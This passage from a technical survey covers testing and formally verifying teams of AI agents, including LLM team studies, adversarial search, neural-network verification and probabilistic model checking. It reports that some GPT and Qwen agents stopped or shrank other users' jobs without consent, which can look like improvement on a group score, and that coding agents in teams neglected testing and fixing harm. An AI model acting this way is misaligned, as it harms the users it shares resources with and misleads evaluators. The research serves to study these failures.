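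*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) gave the same tasks to a single coding agent and to a team of one manager and eight coders, all running the same Claude model. The first task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people. Treating 27 at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each costs an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between catching enough cases and staying within the budget.

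With Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. Neither a model's overall ability nor its result on one task predicted how a team of its copies would behave on another.

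Srinivasan and colleagues' main explanation is diffusion of responsibility. Each coder looked after its own module, and often no agent ran the finished program on real data or repaired the harm this revealed. In a regression over all sepsis runs, the single agent's advantage fell from 24 points to 4 once the analysis controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. This is a correlation, and another Claude model judged the three behaviours from transcripts already knowing how each run had ended. In the recommender task, the explanation held consistently for only one model.

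Mutual review and a group chat did not reliably close the gap. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to provide a safety document and for one coder to be responsible for the whole system's safety, with permission to change any file. In the sepsis task, the share of cases caught was 32 percentage points higher with this remedy than with the ordinary team.

The agents in that study had a common goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each serve a different user and have to share something. They built 77 scenarios in four environments and usually ran each scenario 20 times per arrangement. For comparison, they had one coordinating agent serve all the users. The table gives the results for teams whose members could message each other. The clinic figures are the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient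 losing out, and the other figures are percentages of the best achievable value.

| Environment | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Programmers sharing a queue for code changes | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Patients sharing a clinic's calendar | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the fourth environment, assistants arranged a group meal or trip, and the coordinator met one user's special request about twice as often as the team did.

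The causes differed. With the shared budget, fewer agents took part as the team grew. In teams of four Sonnet 5 agents, 66% acted at least once, compared with 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode. The group usually scored higher in episodes with this interference, so a tester who looked only at the group's score would have counted it as an improvement.

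Among the assistants, the problem was timing. In at least 94% of cases, the special request had gone to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had it in view when it ordered in only 47% to 67%. Paliskara and colleagues blocked the checkout until the agent had read its messages, then reran the failed episodes. With Opus 5, 73% of them succeeded, compared with 46% when they were rerun without the change. Some episodes succeed when rerun unchanged because the agents' behaviour is partly random. A repair therefore has to beat the success rate of unchanged reruns, and a single successful rerun does not show that the repair works.

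Such tests use many tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Running 74 of the scenarios once with a team of Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens, or 46 million per episode. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1% requires 299 episodes without a failure, which would take nearly 14 billion tokens.

### What an unsuccessful search shows

A failure found by a search is real in the simulation, but a fault in the simulator may have caused it. A search that finds no failures proves there are none only if it has tried every case. Otherwise, it may have been too weak to find them.

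In KataGo's nine rounds of attack and defence, for example, the fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries did poorly against the versions they were trained to beat, so those versions looked robust. But the ninth adversary beat every version, even when KataGo examined many positions per move. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training. Another adversary stalled at a 4% win rate against the final version when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, while the ninth won 42% of games against the same version when KataGo examined 65,536.

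A search that finds no failures may mean that the team is robust or that the search is weak. The result is stronger evidence of robustness if the same search, with the same budget, finds failures that the engineer has planted or already knows from an older version. It is weak evidence if the search only repeats old attacks, because a fixed attack is easy to defend against. KataGo's retrained version never lost to the original adversary, but that adversary won 92% of games after further training that used 8% as much compute as the defence.

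The engineer also cannot calculate a failure rate from a search that found no failures, because the confidence bounds hold only for random episodes. With a budget of 10,000 episodes, the engineer could run 3,000 at random and use the other 7,000 for the search. If none of them fails, the random episodes support an upper bound of about one failure in a thousand. The search episodes do not lower that bound, but they may find a failure that the random episodes would miss.

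## Proving properties of the agents' neural networks

A failed search leaves open the inputs it never tried. A proof about a neural network covers every input in a chosen region.

Verifying one decision requires a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of unsafe outputs. Marzari and colleagues give the example of a robot with an obstacle straight ahead. X contains the sensor reading for that scene and every reading that noise could turn it into. Y contains the outputs that score "forward" highest. If f maps no input in X to an output in Y, the robot will never choose "forward" in that scene.

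Two robots' networks can also form one large network whose input is the joint state. X is then the set of joint states in which both robots are at the door, and Y contains only the joint action (go, go).

### Bounding a small network by hand

Suppose a robot at the doorway has two sensor readings, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. Its network has two ReLU neurons, h₁ and h₂, and one output, the score z:

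h₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), z = h₁ − h₂.

The robot goes if z is greater than a threshold c. The engineer wants to prove that it waits for every possible reading.

Interval bound propagation carries a lower and an upper limit through the network:

1. x₂ − x₁ lies between −1 and 1. ReLU turns negative values into 0, so h₁ lies in [0, 1].
2. x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, which ReLU leaves unchanged, so h₂ lies in [0, 2].
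3. The lowest possible z is 0 − 2 and the highest is 1 − 0, so z lies in [−2, 1].

Whether this settles the question depends on the threshold:

| Threshold | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | Proved | The score never exceeds 1 |
| c = −0.5 | Refuted | x₁ = x₂ = 0 gives z = 0, so the robot goes |
| c = 0.5 | Inconclusive | The bound allows scores up to 1, but no input that the engineer tries gives one above 0.5 |

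The highest score the network can produce is 0. The bound of 1 combines h₁ = 1 with h₂ = 0, but no input produces both values, because h₂ is also 1 whenever h₁ is 1.

### Tightening the bound

The simplest way to tighten a loose bound is to split the input region. If x₂ is at most 0.5, then h₁ is at most 0.5, and so is z. If x₂ is at least 0.5, then h₂ is at least 0.5, so z is at most 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Together, these bounds prove the case c = 0.5. Branch-and-bound automates this by setting aside the pieces it has proved and splitting the rest, until it has proved them all, found a counterexample or run out of time.

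With c = 0, splitting the inputs never finishes, because the piece containing x₁ = x₂ = 0 always has an upper bound slightly above 0. Splitting on whether a neuron is on or off works better. If h₁ is on, z = (x₂ − x₁) − (x₁ + x₂) = −2x₁. If it is off, z = −(x₁ + x₂). Neither expression can exceed 0, which completes the proof.

Linear relaxation gets tighter bounds by carrying formulas through the network instead of numbers. If a neuron's input a lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then ReLU(a) is at most u(a − l)/(u − l), a straight line. For h₁ this gives (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2. The input of h₂ is never negative, so h₂ is exactly x₁ + x₂. Subtracting gives

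z ≤ 0.5 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ ≤ 0.5,

which proves the case c = 0.5 without any splitting.

The verifier α,β-CROWN combines linear relaxation with branch-and-bound on a GPU. Any line αa with α between 0 and 1 is a lower bound on ReLU(a), and the tool adjusts these slopes to tighten the overall bound. When branch-and-bound splits a neuron into on and off cases, the β part of the method adds each case's condition to the bound calculation.

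A mixed-integer program describes the network exactly. For each ReLU whose input can have either sign, the engineer adds a variable δ that must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ a, h ≤ uδ, h ≤ a − l(1 − δ).

With δ = 1 they force h = a, and with δ = 0 they force h = 0. A solver can then find the largest possible z, which is 0 here, and an input that produces it. In the worst case it has to try every combination of the δs, as expected for an NP-hard problem.

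### How the tools compare on control policies

Marzari and colleagues compare verifiers on fully connected ReLU policies for aircraft collision avoidance, CartPole, Lunar Lander and Dubins rejoin, in which one aircraft joins another in formation. Each check tests whether sensor noise can change a single decision. Many tools performed similarly on the collision avoidance networks. On the other tasks, bound-propagation tools were consistently faster than exact solvers as the number of checks grew, and α,β-CROWN and ModelVerification.jl scaled well.

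The survey also compares tools that map the unsafe inputs, which helps an engineer decide where to retrain a policy. The table gives each tool's time in seconds and, in brackets, the share of the unsafe region it found.

| Task | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS (aircraft collision avoidance) | 12.8 (90.8%) | 0.65 (90.5%) | 0.3 (90.5%) |
| CartPole | 32.4 (75.5%) | 2 (76.5%) | 4.5 (76.8%) |
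| Lunar Lander | 85.4 (75.1%) | 12.2 (76.5%) | 59 (75.6%) |
| Dubins rejoin | 656 (78.7%) | 260 (85.0%) | 66 (90.1%) |

An exact method took 6,352 seconds (about 1.8 hours) to map the whole unsafe region for VCAS. ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe save most of that time by giving up soundness, with errors of up to 0.5%.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results on a wider range of networks. Of the thirteen tools that took part, α,β-CROWN came first, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on the benchmarks closest to control, followed by two image classification benchmarks for comparison.

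| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu: aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| cersyve: safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 of 12 |
| LSNC-ReLU: stability of a simulated drone | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| LinearizeNN: aircraft taxiing | 203,000 | 4 | 60 of 60 |
| CIFAR-100: convolutional networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
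| ViT: vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

The control networks are small. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers, and α,β-CROWN usually proved a property of one in under three seconds. One of the harder proofs took α,β-CROWN 13 seconds and another tool, nnenum, 67 seconds. Eight other tools reached no result on it within the time limit of about two minutes. LinearizeNN is larger because it includes a second network that generates the camera image the controller takes as input.

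These results cover single queries, not teams acting over time. However, the competition's new input format, VNN-LIB 2.0, allows one query to refer to several networks. This lets an engineer ask whether two robots can both choose "go" in the same scene, without having to merge their networks first.

A sound method can still have a faulty implementation. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN did so once. Ladner and colleagues also note that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, whereas real networks use rounded numbers. A proof with almost no margin may therefore not hold for the network as it runs. It helps to require a small safety margin and to check important results with a second tool.

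### Why attention layers are harder

Transformers use attention layers, which compute how much weight to give each part of the input. On the competition's ViT benchmark, α,β-CROWN settled a smaller share of problems than on CIFAR-100, although the transformers had at least 30 times fewer parameters. The benchmarks differ in other ways too, but attention is harder to bound.

A ReLU has one input and consists of two straight pieces, whereas an attention layer multiplies a query by a key, both of which depend on the network's input. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes the usual approach, which bounds each product xy with one plane above it and another below. If x and y both lie between −1 and 1, the upper plane is x − y + 1. At x = 1 and y = −1, the plane's value is 3 and the product is −1, an error of 4. Over the same range,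 the upper line for a ReLU is off by at most 0.5.

The layer then applies softmax, which turns scores into weights that add up to 1. Softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, so a verifier that approximates each operation separately loosens its bounds at every step. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that intervals also don't capture how the weights depend on each other. With two scores between −1 and 1, each weight can be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.88. Separate intervals allow both weights to be 0.88 at once, although they must add up to 1.

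*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) removes some of this slack by computing the tightest bound that intervals on the scores allow. The paper proves that any tighter bound needs more information, such as how the scores depend on each other or how they relate to the values that the weights multiply.

ACT, another tool in the competition, reported proofs for all 200 ViT problems. This is weak evidence that it handles transformers better, because the benchmark's designers had removed most cases with counterexamples, so a tool that reports proofs of false properties may go undetected. ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other benchmarks.

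Some methods now work on much larger transformers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports one that checks the next word predicted by GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, in about 18 seconds per sample on one processor core. Each check covers small changes to a single input. An agent that uses a transformer as its memory is harder to check because its input grows with its history.

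### From one decision to a whole episode

Suppose an engineer proves that a robot's network always makes it brake when an obstacle is within one metre. If the robot needs 1.5 metres to stop, it can brake every time and still hit the obstacle. To prove a whole episode safe, the engineer has to include a model of the environment in the proof, covering how the robot's speed and braking distance affect where it stops.

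Hosseini and colleagues do this for several agents with memory. They combine the agents' networks and the environment into one function, e. From the joint state x and the agents' hidden states h, e computes each agent's observation, action and updated memory, then returns the possible next states. Disturbances such as wind can make several next states possible, but e does not assign them probabilities. A proof therefore covers every disturbance in the model, but if a requirement fails, the method does not show how often.

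Applying e repeatedly unrolls the system over time. Bound propagation through time starts with a box that contains every allowed joint state and hidden state, and passes it through e once per step. To illustrate this, Hosseini and colleagues use the two-neuron network above with an output that also remembers its previous value:

zₜ = ReLU(h₁ − h₂ + zₜ₋₁), with z₀ = 0.

The two readings can take any values between 0 and 1 at each step. Since h₁ − h₂ has an upper bound of 1, the upper bound on z is 1 after one step, 2 after two and 3 after three. The method can therefore prove that z is at most 2 after two steps but not after three. In reality, h₁ − h₂ is never positive, so z stays at 0.

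The recursive mixed-integer encoding settles the third step. It creates variables for the state and memory at every step and links each step to the one before, instead of keeping only a box. This lets the solver account for the fact that h₁ and h₂ depend on the same readings. Bound propagation still helps, because it shows that the input of h₂ is never negative, so that neuron needs no on-off variable. Hosseini and colleagues call this adaptive splitting. In their ten-step Lunar Lander checks, it made the exact method three and a half to four times faster.

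Lasso search looks for a run that returns to an earlier joint state, with the same hidden states, before the team has finished its job. Finding one is enough to show that the team may never finish, because it can repeat the loop forever. The simplest case is two robots that wait at the doorway with unchanged memories. The search needs the exact encoding, since a loop found in an over-approximation may not exist in the real system.

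However, the published algorithm can report a loop where none exists, because it reports one whenever some state is reachable at two different times, even if the two visits belong to different runs. Suppose a robot moves one cell forward at every step and can start in cell 0 or cell 1. It can be in cell 1 at time 0 by starting there, or at time 1 by starting in cell 0. The algorithm would report a loop, although the robot never returns to a cell. A correct search must require a single run to visit the same state twice.

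To prove that a team stays safe forever, the engineer looks for an **inductive invariant**. This is a set of combinations of joint state and hidden states that includes every allowed start, contains only safe combinations, and has the property that any step from inside the set stays in the set. Every run therefore starts in the set and never leaves it.

Hosseini and colleagues look for such sets in two ways. The first collects the states reachable from the allowed initial states until another step adds nothing new. The second begins with every conceivable state and applies e until only safe states remain, and it checks the early steps from the allowed initial states separately. They used these methods to prove that one of their CartPole policies keeps the pole balanced indefinitely.

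### Results for several agents, and why they stop there

The multi-agent experiments use Simple Spread with two and four agents. Each agent's policy has two recurrent layers of eight units, and the agents can start anywhere in a square with sides of length 2. The two requirements concern only the first agent and do not mention collisions:

- `F<=t G<=t "near"`: within t steps, the agent gets close to a landmark and then stays close to one for t more steps.
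- `G<=t F<=t "near"`: at each of the first t steps, the agent is close to a landmark or will be within t steps.

Hosseini and colleagues tested every t from 0 to 9. Because the time limits add up, the longest checks look 18 steps ahead. Bound propagation alone was not enough, but the exact encoding settled every case within the 10,000-second limit. The solving time grew almost exponentially with t.

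The reported verdicts are less reliable than the running times. The study reports that the first requirement holds and the second fails, which is impossible because if the first holds, the agent is close to a landmark at step t, and that is enough to satisfy the second. The experiments therefore show how large a problem the method can handle, but not whether these agents meet the requirements.

The horizons are short partly because looseness in the bounds compounds with each step. Bound propagation alone settled all the Lunar Lander checks for one and two steps, one of the three for three steps, and none for four or more. If each step made the box 5% wider than necessary, it would be about 11 times too wide after 50 steps and 17,000 times too wide after 200, the horizon of the doorway requirement. Exact encodings avoid this but need more variables. With one on-off variable per unit, four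 agents with 16 units each need up to 1,152 variables over 18 steps, before counting any for the environment, compared with at most 300 for an ACAS Xu network.

More agents also make the boxes looser, because a box leaves out how the robots' positions depend on each other, as in the false alarm at the doorway. If ten robots drive in a line, one metre apart, and the leader can start anywhere along ten metres of corridor, the box includes cases where neighbouring robots are in the same place. A false alarm for any of the 45 pairs of robots would block the proof.

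Splitting the starting region can remove such false alarms, but the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of robots. If each robot has two coordinates and the tool cuts each coordinate's range in half once, two robots give 16 pieces, four give 256 and ten give about a million. An encoding that stores the leader's position and the gaps between robots avoids many of these splits because it keeps the relationship that makes the team safe.

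## Model checking the behaviour of the whole team

The proofs in the previous section can show whether a failure is possible, but not how often it happens. Probabilistic model checking calculates the exact probability of a failure in a model of the whole team, over episodes of any length.

### Building the induced Markov chain

Two robots must go through the doorway, A first and then B. Each can be outside the doorway, in it or past it, which gives nine combinations of positions. If both are in the doorway, they have collided. A carries a heavy load, so its wheels slip in one step out of ten and it stays where it is. The trained policies are deterministic: A always tries to move forward, while B waits as long as A is outside and follows as soon as A is in the doorway.

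A program builds the induced Markov chain like this:

1. It starts with the initial state, in which both robots are outside.
2. It works out what each robot observes in that state and runs each network to get the joint action.
3. It looks up this joint action in the written model and adds every possible next state, with its probability.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for each new state until no more appear.

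| State | Joint action | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Both outside | A goes, B waits | State 2 with probability 0.9, state 1 with probability 0.1 |
| 2. A in the doorway, B outside | Both go | State 3 with probability 0.9, state 5 with probability 0.1 |
| 3. A through, B in the doorway | B goes | State 4 |
| 4. Both through | None | The episode ends |
| 5. Collision | None | The episode ends |

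The other four combinations, such as B in the doorway with A still outside, are missing because these policies never lead to them.

If pᵢ is the probability of an eventual collision from state i, then p₃ = 0 and

p₂ = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9p₃, p₁ = 0.1p₁ + 0.9p₂.

Both p₁ and p₂ are therefore 0.1. The team collides in 10% of episodes, ten times the limit in the doorway specification. The chain also shows that the collisions happen because B follows too closely when A slips.

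For a requirement with a time limit, the model checker sets the value of state 5 to 1 and all other values to 0, then applies the equations once per step. This gives a p₁ of 0.09 after two steps, 0.099 after three, and practically 0.1 after 200.

### How much smaller the chain is

COOL-MC builds these chains for trained policies and calculates the result with Storm, a probabilistic model checker like PRISM. In a study first published in 2023, Gross extended the tool to teams whose members take turns. The state records whose turn it is, and a wrapper runs that agent's network. *Model Checking for Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Reactive Defense Methods* (Gross, Schmidl and colleagues, 2023) extends the tool to cooperative teams whose members act at the same time.

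Both studies used a laptop with 16 GB of memory to compare the induced chain with the full model, which includes every action the agents could choose.

| Task | States in the full model | States in the chain | Time for the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three trains on a shared network | 217 | 11 | 7 seconds |
| Job shop with four machines | 10.3 million | 11,629 | 2.3 hours |
| End of a Pokémon battle | 31.5 million | 6,720 | 6.7 minutes |
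| Whole Pokémon battle | Out of memory | Not completed | Over 24 hours |
| Bandit game, 25 agents | Out of memory | 50 | 5 seconds |
| Bandit game, 100 agents | Out of memory | 100 | 4.9 minutes |

In the job shop, the machines must finish two jobs in the right order, on time and within an energy budget. Each machine has three possible actions, so the full model has about 197 transitions per state, while the chain has 2.3. Storm ran out of memory on the full model after 22 minutes. In the chain, the team finishes the jobs with probability 58%.

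The full model is still useful when it fits in memory, because it shows the best result any policy could achieve. For the trains, the highest possible probability that all three arrive is 99%, and the trained team also reaches 99%. Nobody knows how close the job-shop team's 58% is to the best possible result.

In the bandit game, each agent in turn chooses between a safer and a riskier option. The largest full model that Storm could check had 23 agents and 100,663,296 states (12 × 2²³). Storm could check the induced chain for 100 agents, but that chain had only 100 states and 100 transitions. Every state therefore has exactly one successor, so chance plays no part. Each state probably represents one agent's turn.

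This result shows that a large number of agents does not by itself make a team hard to check, but it does not show that the method can handle 100 agents that affect each other in complicated ways. The Pokémon battle has only two agents, but building its chain took more than a day because random damage, limited items and changing health create so many reachable states. Far fewer states are reachable near the end of a battle, with 20 health points each instead of 100. Three agents collecting coins on a 4 by 4 grid had a chain of only 199 states, but checking it still revealed a 36% probability of collision.

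The time per state can also grow with the number of agents. The 100-agent bandit chain had twice as many states as the 25-agent chain but took about 60 times as long. Gross, Schmidl and colleagues attribute a similar slowdown in their cooperative teams to a function that COOL-MC calls once for every possible joint action when it adds a state. For n agents with two actions each, that means 2ⁿ calls per state.

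They measured this with the dining philosophers, a standard problem in which agents around a table must share forks to eat. The full model ran out of memory at 11 agents. The chain worked for up to 18 agents, which takes 262,144 calls per state. At 19, the written model was too large to load. Since the policies choose only one joint action in each state, a better implementation could avoid most of these calls.

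### Adding attacks and defences to the chain

A chain can include other components between the environment and the agents. Gross, Schmidl and colleagues added an attacker that shifts each number in an agent's observation by at most 0.1, in a direction that makes the network's normal choice look worse. They also tested denoisers, networks trained to restore the original observation. In each state, the program calculates the altered observation, passes it through the denoiser if there is one, and then runs the policy.

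| Failure | Policies alone | With attack | With denoiser | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job shop: jobs not finished | 42% | 44% | 42% | 42% |
| Job shop: budget runs out | 0.4% | 10% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Trains: not all arrive | 1% | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Three philosophers: fork collision or starvation | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The attack barely changed the probability of finishing the jobs but made running out of money 25 times as likely, so an engineer who checked only whether the jobs were finished would have missed most of the damage.

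The denoisers fully protected the job shop and the trains. For the philosophers, they made failure certain even without an attack, possibly because their training data came from only seven states and altered copies of them. Since a defence can itself cause failure, the check should include it as well as the policies.

These probabilities apply to one particular attack, and another way of shifting the observations by up to 0.1 might do more harm. To cover every such shift, the engineer would have to make the attacker's choice nondeterministic in the model or bound the networks' outputs over the whole range of shifts.

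### What the method requires

The engineer has to write a finite model of the environment in PRISM's language. In both studies, a state is a list of whole numbers, so a robot's position has to be rounded to a grid cell. Each chain also begins in one initial state, so the engineer has to add any other allowed starting states to the model.

COOL-MC treats every policy as deterministic by always using its most likely action, which can greatly change the result. Suppose each robot at the doorway goes with probability 51% at every step. COOL-MC would make both robots go and report a collision probability of 100%, when the true probability is 34%. If each robot goes with probability 49%, COOL-MC would make both wait and report 0%, when the true probability is 32%. The check is valid only if the deployed robots also always use their most likely action. Markov chains can represent random policies,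 as in the coin-tossing example, but each state then has more successors.

The policies must also be memoryless. For a recurrent policy, the chain's state would have to include the hidden state, which may never repeat exactly, so the program could keep finding new states until the episode ends.

It is less of a problem if each agent sees only part of the state. Gross, Schmidl and colleagues require the agents' combined observations to reveal the full state, but the construction doesn't need this, because the program has access to the full state and can compute each agent's observation from it.

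The most recent applications of COOL-MC have a single decision-maker. *COOL-MC* (2026) checks policies for maintaining a network of bridges, and *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) checks treatment policies in a model of intensive care. The sepsis study also removed the policy's inputs one at a time and recalculated the survival probability to find which mattered most. An engineer could use the same test on a team, for example to see whether its safety depends on one robot's messages.

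### When some policies are not fixed

Suppose robot A keeps its trained policy but an unknown robot replaces B. The program now has to add the successors of both actions the new robot could take in every state. If the new robot goes at the first step, A enters the doorway at the same time with probability 0.9 and they collide. The worst-case collision probability is therefore at least 90%, compared with 10% for the partner A trained with.

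If A's policy is open too, the model becomes a game. PRISM-games, an extension of PRISM, calculates what a coalition can guarantee against everyone else. Parker describes its main method, value iteration, which repeatedly updates the value of every state, as in the time-limited calculation above. In a turn-based game, the update uses the best action for the coalition in states where the coalition moves, and the worst action for the coalition in states where its opponents move.

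Turn-based models can give misleading answers for robots that act at the same time. Suppose robot A is trying to get through the doorway and robot B is trying to stop it. If B moves first and A can see its choice, A can always do the opposite, so its guaranteed probability of getting through is 1. If A moves first, B can copy it every time, so A collides or waits forever and the guaranteed probability is 0.

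In a concurrent game, PRISM-games instead solves a small table of payoffs in each state. For the doorway, the entries are A's probabilities of getting through, and v is the value if both robots wait and try again:

| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | 0 | 1 |
| **A waits** | 1 | v |

A's best strategy is to go with probability (1 − v)/(2 − v), which gives it a 1/(2 − v) probability of success whatever B does. Starting from v = 0, the updates give 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, which is the k/(k + 1) guarantee from the section on specifications. For larger tables, the tool finds the best probabilities by linear programming.

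The usual rule is to stop updating when the values hardly change, but the remaining error can be much larger than the last change. At the doorway, the change per update falls below one millionth after about 1,000 updates. The value is then 0.999, while the limit is 1, so the error is about 1,000 times the last change. For turn-based games, Parker mentions interval iteration, which tracks a lower and an upper bound on the value and so shows how large the error can be.

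### Equilibria and shared signals

Agents can have different goals without being opponents. In these cases, PRISM-games gives each agent its own payoff table and looks for a Nash equilibrium, the kind of equilibrium described earlier. If there are several, the tool can choose the one with the highest total payoff or the one with the smallest differences between the agents' payoffs.

The fairest equilibrium can be bad for every agent. In the three-car intersection example from Kwiatkowska and colleagues, a car scores 5 for getting through, −5 for yielding while others proceed, and −10 if all three yield. In the fairest Nash equilibrium, the cars nearly always yield and each scores between −9 and −10 on average.

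A shared signal, like a traffic light, solves this problem. In a correlated equilibrium, each car gets an instruction from the signal, and no car gains by disobeying. Car 2 yields half the time and the other two cars yield the other half, so each car scores 0 on average. Correlated equilibria are also easier to compute, since one linear program finds the one with the highest total score.

### Uncertain probabilities and the largest games solved

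These methods assume that the engineer knows every probability exactly, but in practice a 10% chance of slipping is an estimate. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) extended PRISM-games to accept ranges, such as 9% to 11%, and to calculate the result for the worst values in those ranges. The extension covers games between two players or two coalitions.

With a two-hour limit on a computer with 16 GB of memory, it solved games with over 2 million states between opponents. The largest took 71 minutes, compared with 78 minutes when the probabilities were exact. The largest game it solved for equilibria had 413,035 states and took 55 minutes.

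The number of actions available to players often affects model-checking time more than the number of states does. With exact probabilities, checking a communication network model with 104,897 states took 59 minutes because its players often had more than one action to choose from. A model of Aloha, a protocol for sharing a radio channel, had four times as many states but took less than four minutes to check because its players almost never had a choice.

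Small uncertainties can also have a large effect on the result. In one test, two robots had to reach their goals within 12 steps without crashing, and their success probabilities in the best equilibrium added up to 0.49. Allowing an error of 0.01 in each uncertain transition probability lowered the total to 0.40 and increased the running time from 9 seconds to 48 minutes, although the game had only 20,450 states.

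### Adding neural perception

The games so far have finitely many states, but cameras and other sensors measure a continuous world. In *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games*, Yan, Santos and colleagues (2022) use neural networks to sort continuous positions into finitely many categories, such as grid cells. The agents choose actions by ordinary rules or by strategies that the method calculates. The networks handle only perception, unlike the end-to-end policies in most multi-agent reinforcement learning.

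The method divides the continuous space into regions within which the networks' outputs and the rewards are constant. It then runs value iteration on the regions instead of individual points. At each update, it splits a region if the same action, taken from different parts of that region, can lead to regions with different values. With ReLU networks and piecewise-linear movement, the regions have flat sides, so linear programming can process them.

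The solved example has two vehicles and two parking spots in a square. Solving it took 46 updates and 64 minutes, and produced 8,192 regions. The perception model was a linear regression rather than a deep network, so the test shows that the algorithm works but not that it can handle realistic vision.

Some of the calculated behaviour was odd. In one part of the square, where a crash was unavoidable, a vehicle drove away from its parking spot to delay the crash, because its objective discounted later losses.

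*Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022) looks for equilibria over a fixed number of steps. The method starts from one state and runs the perception networks in every state the agents could reach. It works with any type of network because it needs only the network's outputs, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps.

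They also found that choosing the best equilibrium separately at each step can produce an arbitrarily bad overall result. In a parking game with six steps, this approach sent one vehicle to collect a bonus, which left it too little time to park. With an algorithm that improved the plan as a whole, both vehicles parked and the total was higher. The parking games were small, with 258 states for six steps and 386 for eight.

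The second example is closer to a real system. Two aircraft each carry a collision-avoidance system that uses nine neural networks to recommend a change in climb rate every second. The pilots decide how to respond, based partly on how much they trust the system. Equilibrium strategies brought the aircraft to a safe vertical separation sooner than strategies that treated the pilots as opponents.

Both neuro-symbolic methods assume that every agent can base its decisions on the full state, including parts that its sensors miss. Real robots with partial views may be unable to carry out the strategies these methods find. A guarantee for a coalition can therefore overstate what its members can do, or what its opponents can do if they see less than the model assumes. In 2022 Yan and colleagues knew of no general algorithm for solving such games with partial views.

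## Replacing the team with a simpler model and checking it in parts

An engineer can build the induced Markov chain of a whole team only if its reachable states fit in memory. For a larger team, the engineer can shrink the problem by simplifying the environment or the policies, checking the team in parts, or proving that a result for a small team holds for every larger one. Each method leaves something out of the model, so the engineer also has to show that the omission does not affect the result.

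### Merging states of the environment

Checking a warehouse for deadlock may require knowing which aisle a robot is in, but not which floor tile. State-space abstraction merges states that differ only in details the check doesn't require. *An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors (Extended Version)* (El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León, 2021) applies it to a building where agents collect six flags while cameras watch the routes between rooms. The task has about 15,000 states with one agent and about 820 million with three.

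The smaller model replaces single moves with options, which are sequences of moves, such as walking from a hall into a room. The agents choose new options together once all of them have finished their old ones.

If the merged states are bisimilar, a PCTL formula is true in the small model exactly when it is true in the large one. Bisimilar states have the same labels and, for each choice of actions, the same probability of moving to each group of merged states.

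The risk within one option depends on the route. Between one hall and its room, a camera has an 18% chance of catching an agent on the direct route and a 6% chance on a hidden one. Nobody knows in advance which route a trained agent will learn, so El Mqirmi and colleagues build two versions of the small model. They use the version with the higher figures to check safety requirements, such as a less than 15% chance that the cameras catch all three agents, and the version with the lower figures to see how well the team could do.

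They state their requirements in a fragment of PCTL without "next step" or time limits. An option can last any number of steps, so the small model no longer tracks how many steps have passed, which it would need to do to check a requirement such as "within 200 steps".

### Distilling networks into decision trees

Policy distillation trains a simple policy to copy a complicated one. The copy is often a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action, because a program can translate these questions directly into a model checker's language. *MAVIPER* (2022) extended an earlier single-agent method to teams by distilling the agents' trees in a coordinated way.

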